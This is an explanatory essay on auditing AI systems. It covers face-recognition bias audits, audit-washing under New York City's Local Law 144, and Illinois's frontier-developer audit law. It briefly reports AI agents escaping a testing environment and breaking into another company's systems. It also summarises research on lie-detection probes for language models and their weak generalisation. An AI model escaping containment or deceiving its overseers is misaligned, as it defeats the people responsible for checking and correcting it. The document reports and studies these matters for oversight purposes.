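Amazon disputed the results in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, a post by a manager at AWS, its cloud computing division. The manager wrote that the researchers had used an outdated version, which Amazon had improved significantly in November 2018. Amazon had since tested the new version on more than 12,000 faces from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy. If so, a company outside the first study also improved its product, though later, which makes it harder to credit the original audit with the difference. But the post gives neither the images nor the error rates, so readers can't check Amazon's result.

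Amazon also objected that the researchers had not stated their confidence threshold, the score below which a user disregards the software's answer. The choice of threshold can greatly change the measured error rate. In its own version of the test, IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and found a rate about five times as high. Both methods are legitimate, but a customer who uses every answer will get results closer to the researchers' figure.

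Amazon's third objection was that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are, which is the task that matters to the police. The objection is fair, but it does not settle whether face recognition has similar problems. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 algorithms and found that, when algorithms checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false positives were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

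A successful repair can cause new harm. After the first audit, IBM built a more varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, and the people who had uploaded them could not have agreed to their use in face recognition. The new data would look like an improvement in an audit that measured only error rates, but answering a datasheet's questions about consent would expose the problem.

### What outside auditors lack

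*Gender Shades* was unusually easy to carry out because anyone could buy the services, a few thousand queries were enough, and the right answer for each photograph was known. Auditors of a hiring tool or a bank's credit model often cannot access the system at all. Testing a product in ways its owner did not intend may also breach its terms of service or the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law.

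Auditors also lack common standards. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini found no clear definition of an effective audit. They recommended that companies disclose the main findings of audits and that auditors be formally evaluated and perhaps accredited. Without such measures, customers have little way to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

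Outside audits are also weak because companies usually have no duty to respond to them. IBM and Microsoft chose to act on *Gender Shades*, but they could have ignored it. In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues looked at audits by regulators, journalists, academics and others, and found that only some led to the accountability they were meant to achieve. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. They concluded that audits alone would probably not hold developers to account, and that much depends on the institutions around the audits.

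### Levels of assurance for frontier AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed such institutions for the companies that build the most capable models. The auditors would examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

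The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them.

| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader look at the company | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
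| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust than at level 2 | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An honest label of this kind would be useful because a buyer who saw that a company had passed only a level 1 audit would know that the auditors could have missed a determined attempt to deceive them. Findings would also expire when the facts behind them changed, since a model update can make an audit misleading within days.

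Brundage and colleagues address most of the gaps that earlier researchers described. They want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, an accreditation scheme, and a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States. To protect their independence, auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a company they might audit. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Several of the authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. These organisations would gain from greater demand for audits, but the proposal would also subject them to closer supervision.

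### How much access an audit needs

Outside auditors still have to negotiate for access, even after serious incidents. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, which METR carried out. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have much more access than this.

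Companies resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues therefore asked what an auditor gains from it, and whether more data or computing power could take its place. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internal working each probe could access, how many queries or responses it had, and how large it was. Access ranged from the model's final answer alone to the layers of computation behind it.

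They tried three tasks. The first was to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups. When the probe was reasonably large, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This fits with *Gender Shades*, which exposed large gaps using a customer's access and a good set of photographs.

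The second task was to catch a company that cheats by returning the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final prediction stayed at about 0.5, however much data or computing power they had. Probes did better when given the raw score behind the prediction, and better still with access to some of the layers. An auditor with customer-level access may therefore be able to measure a bias well if the company answers honestly, but be unable to tell whether it does.

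The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one internal layer improved detection greatly, and further layers added little. Probes with 3,000 responses but no internal access scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of probes with 100 responses and one layer. With 3,000 responses and one layer, the score was 0.98. A company that refuses full access could therefore give auditors limited internal access without greatly reducing the audit's value.

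These results come from a narrow set of tests. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny and used artificial data, and other auditing methods might do better with the same resources. The lie detectors were trained on cases where the system prompt (background instructions that the model receives before the user's question) told the model to deceive. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on this kind of lie but only 0.67 on other kinds. An auditor who tested such a detector only on the kind of lie it was trained on could be far too confident in declaring a model honest.

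## Laws that require audits, and the problem of audit-washing

Audit-washing is using an audit to justify claims that it is too narrow, too weak or not independent enough to support. Even an accurate audit can mislead people this way. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu described the problem in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a 2022 report from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. According to Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices*, the report warns that a badly designed audit is meaningless at best, and at worst deflects attention from harm or even excuses it. The stakes are higher when the law rewards an audit. Goodman and Trehu's *Algorithmic Auditing* (2023) notes that passing one can be a condition of immunity from liability.

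Four conditions make audit-washing easy. If auditors have no agreed standard, a company can pick a test that it expects to pass. The audit may cover only a small part of what the company sells. An auditor who depends on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Finally, a bad result may have no consequences for the company.

HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, gave an early example of the second condition. In January 2021 it announced that an outside firm, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. The firm had examined one use of the product, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and wrote in Fast Company that it could not support a conclusion about all of HireVue's assessments. The audit did not cover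 features that critics objected to, such as the analysis of applicants' faces. HireVue also said it had stopped using facial analysis, but the audit gave no evidence on whether that analysis had been biased.

### What New York City requires

A law can remove some of these conditions by specifying what auditors must measure and who may conduct the audits. New York City tried this with Local Law 144, which it passed in late 2021 and began to enforce on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

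The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotion. Most employers rent these tools from software companies, which have no duties under the law even though they usually hold the model and the training data. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to override other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same product and only one need an audit, depending on how each describes its own decisions.

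An employer covered by the law must hire an independent auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or in the result. The audit must be less than a year old while the tool is in use. The employer must also publish a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates who object have no right to a human review unless another law gives them one, for example because of a disability. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

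### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is a short calculation. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, gives the example of a tool that screens 100 men and 100 women and advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each rate by the highest one gives the impact ratio, which is 1 for men and 0.8 for women. The women's ratio is exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule, the guideline that the auditors of pymetrics used. If only 39 women had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78, which federal agencies would generally regard as evidence of adverse impact. Auditors repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race.

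Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. Few employers use the median as their cut-off, so the published ratio can miss a disparity among the applicants they select. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, then 4% of the women and 16% of the men are interviewed, which gives a ratio of 0.25.

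Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing that figure, and may go on using the tool. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and the published figure could help someone sue under them. Wright and colleagues point out that this gives employers a reason to stay silent. A federal discrimination case could cost much more than the fine for not publishing, which is at most $547,500 for a single violation that lasts all year. The law does not make clear, however, whether the city should count violations by tool, applicant or job advertisement.

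### Employers that published nothing

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates across 391 employers. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

The evidence doesn't show that the roughly 95 per cent of employers without a published report were breaking the law. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have paid for an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others have broken the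 law. When the researchers wrote to employers to check their results, 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law did not apply to them.

The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. But a real job seeker would probably have done no better than the students, who had training and still often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages.

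There are some signs that employers hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but in interviews for a companion study, people who work for audit firms said that many tools on the market score below that level. They also said that several firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 from its website before the students began. The employer did not answer the researchers' questions, and it may simply have stopped using the tool.

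Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, later gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Of the 116 audits they found in 44 reports, 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit contains many ratios, so a single low one is not very surprising, especially for a small group. Still, many employers published unflattering figures, which makes it less likely that most were hiding them. The audits covered only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

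### What the published audits leave out

The published figures are also less reliable than they look, because 83 per cent of the audits left out applicants who had not given their race or sex. In several audits, applicants with missing information outnumbered those with complete information.

A small change to the earlier example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the women's ratio is a comfortable 0.9, and that another 20 applicants did not state their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the extremes by assigning all the unknown applicants to one group and leaving the other group's rate unchanged:

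- If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45/120, or 0.375, and their ratio would fall to 0.75.
- If all 20 were women and all advanced, the rate would be 65/120, or 0.54, and the ratio would rise to 1.08.

The same published figures could therefore come from a tool that breaches the four-fifths rule or from one that slightly favours women. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. The share fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others. They recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate of applicants who gave no details, which could narrow the range of possible ratios.

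Auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The rule avoids unreliable figures, but it often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the published results.

The law also allows audits that contain little or no data about the employer's own hiring. Employers can pool data with other companies that use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. If too little real data exists, auditors may use "test data", as they did in 16 per cent of the reports. One approach generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores put about half of any large group above the median, so the ratios will usually be near 1, however the tool scores real applicants.

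Some companies drew strong conclusions from these audits. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools "passed" verdicts even where the vast majority of applicants had missing information, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Another audit, which used only test data, marked every result green. These are clear cases of audit-washing, and the law made them easier by requiring a document called a "bias audit" without defining what result would count as good, so vendors and auditors could supply their own verdicts.

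### Enforcement, and the case for the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints, which works poorly when applicants can't tell whether a tool has assessed them or whether the law covers it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one. Some of these companies may turn out not to be covered by the law, but the gap suggests that the department was missing problems that another public body could find.

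Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out the audits the law requires and would gain customers from stricter enforcement.

There is still a reasonable case for the law. Before it took effect, outsiders had almost no figures on how hiring tools treated different groups. Researchers discovered the random scores and the missing applicants only because the law had forced employers to publish something. Gerchick and colleagues have released the results as a public dataset. Wright and colleagues, among the law's sharpest critics, think it is most likely to help inside companies, by making managers measure what a tool does and discuss whether they need it.

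Some employers changed their behaviour. One told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers who had stopped using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. We don't know whether applicants benefited. Human recruiters can discriminate too, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for recruiters' decisions.

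### The Illinois audit of frontier developers

Illinois will require audits of a very different kind of company. Its legislature passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the first audits are not due until 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single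 incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with weapons such as biological ones, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control, so it excludes bias in hiring.

From 2028 each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework explains, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must also publish a report with each new model, which can be a system card if it contains the required information. Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the company has met these duties and assesses its internal controls. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act,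 but the bill limits it to the section on frameworks and reports. The duties to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections.

California and New York had already passed similar laws for developers of this size. Both require published frameworks and incident reports, though California allows 15 days for a report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that the public relies largely on what developers write about themselves under those two laws. In Illinois, an independent auditor will have to check what a developer writes.

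The Illinois law deals with some of the conditions for audit-washing better than Local Law 144 does.

| Condition | Local Law 144 | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed standard | Fixed formula, but no pass mark | Duties in the law, plus the developer's own framework |
| Narrow scope | Race and sex, one tool at a time | Management of catastrophic risk across the company |
| Dependent auditor | No financial stake, but the employer chooses and pays | No financial interest on either side and no fee that depends on the result, but the developer chooses and pays |
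| No consequence | Fines for a missing audit or notice, none for a bad ratio | Fines for a missing audit and for breaking the framework |

Under the Act, the auditor must receive all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Local Law 144 has no comparable rule. The Act still lets the developer make auditors read the material on its premises and stop them from taking notes. It is also unclear whether "materials" include the model itself. An auditor who sees only documents could confirm that the developer ran a safety test, but could not repeat the test to check the reported result.

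The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the requirements, recommend improvements, explain the methods used and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, and send the copy to the state. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must explain the removals as far as it safely can. These removals could still make a thorough report much less useful to outside readers.

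If a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company the audit rule covers, so the money alone is unlikely to deter anyone. A public report that a company broke its own safety rules might be a stronger deterrent. Developers don't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but a report of a violation would give the attorney general a basis for a case.

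The greatest weakness of the Illinois audit is that it judges developers against promises they write themselves. The Act lists the subjects a framework must address but lets the developer decide what to promise on each. Suppose one company promises never to release a model that gives a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon, and another promises only to "take test results into account". If both release the same dangerous model, the first has broken its framework, but the second may pass its audit. Companies therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks, or to weaken strict ones before the first audits in 2028. From then on they must publish and justify any material change, so critics could at least see a company weakening its promises.

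TechNet, a group that represents technology executives, raised a different objection during the debate on the bill. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports its warning that private companies would have to make highly subjective judgements about safety without clear national standards. Under the Act, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but for frontier AI these are still mostly proposals, such as the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues. Checking a company against its own framework avoids some of the subjective judgements that worry TechNet, because the auditor does not have to decide how much risk is acceptable. For the same reason, a clean report will not mean that an independent expert considers the company's models safe.
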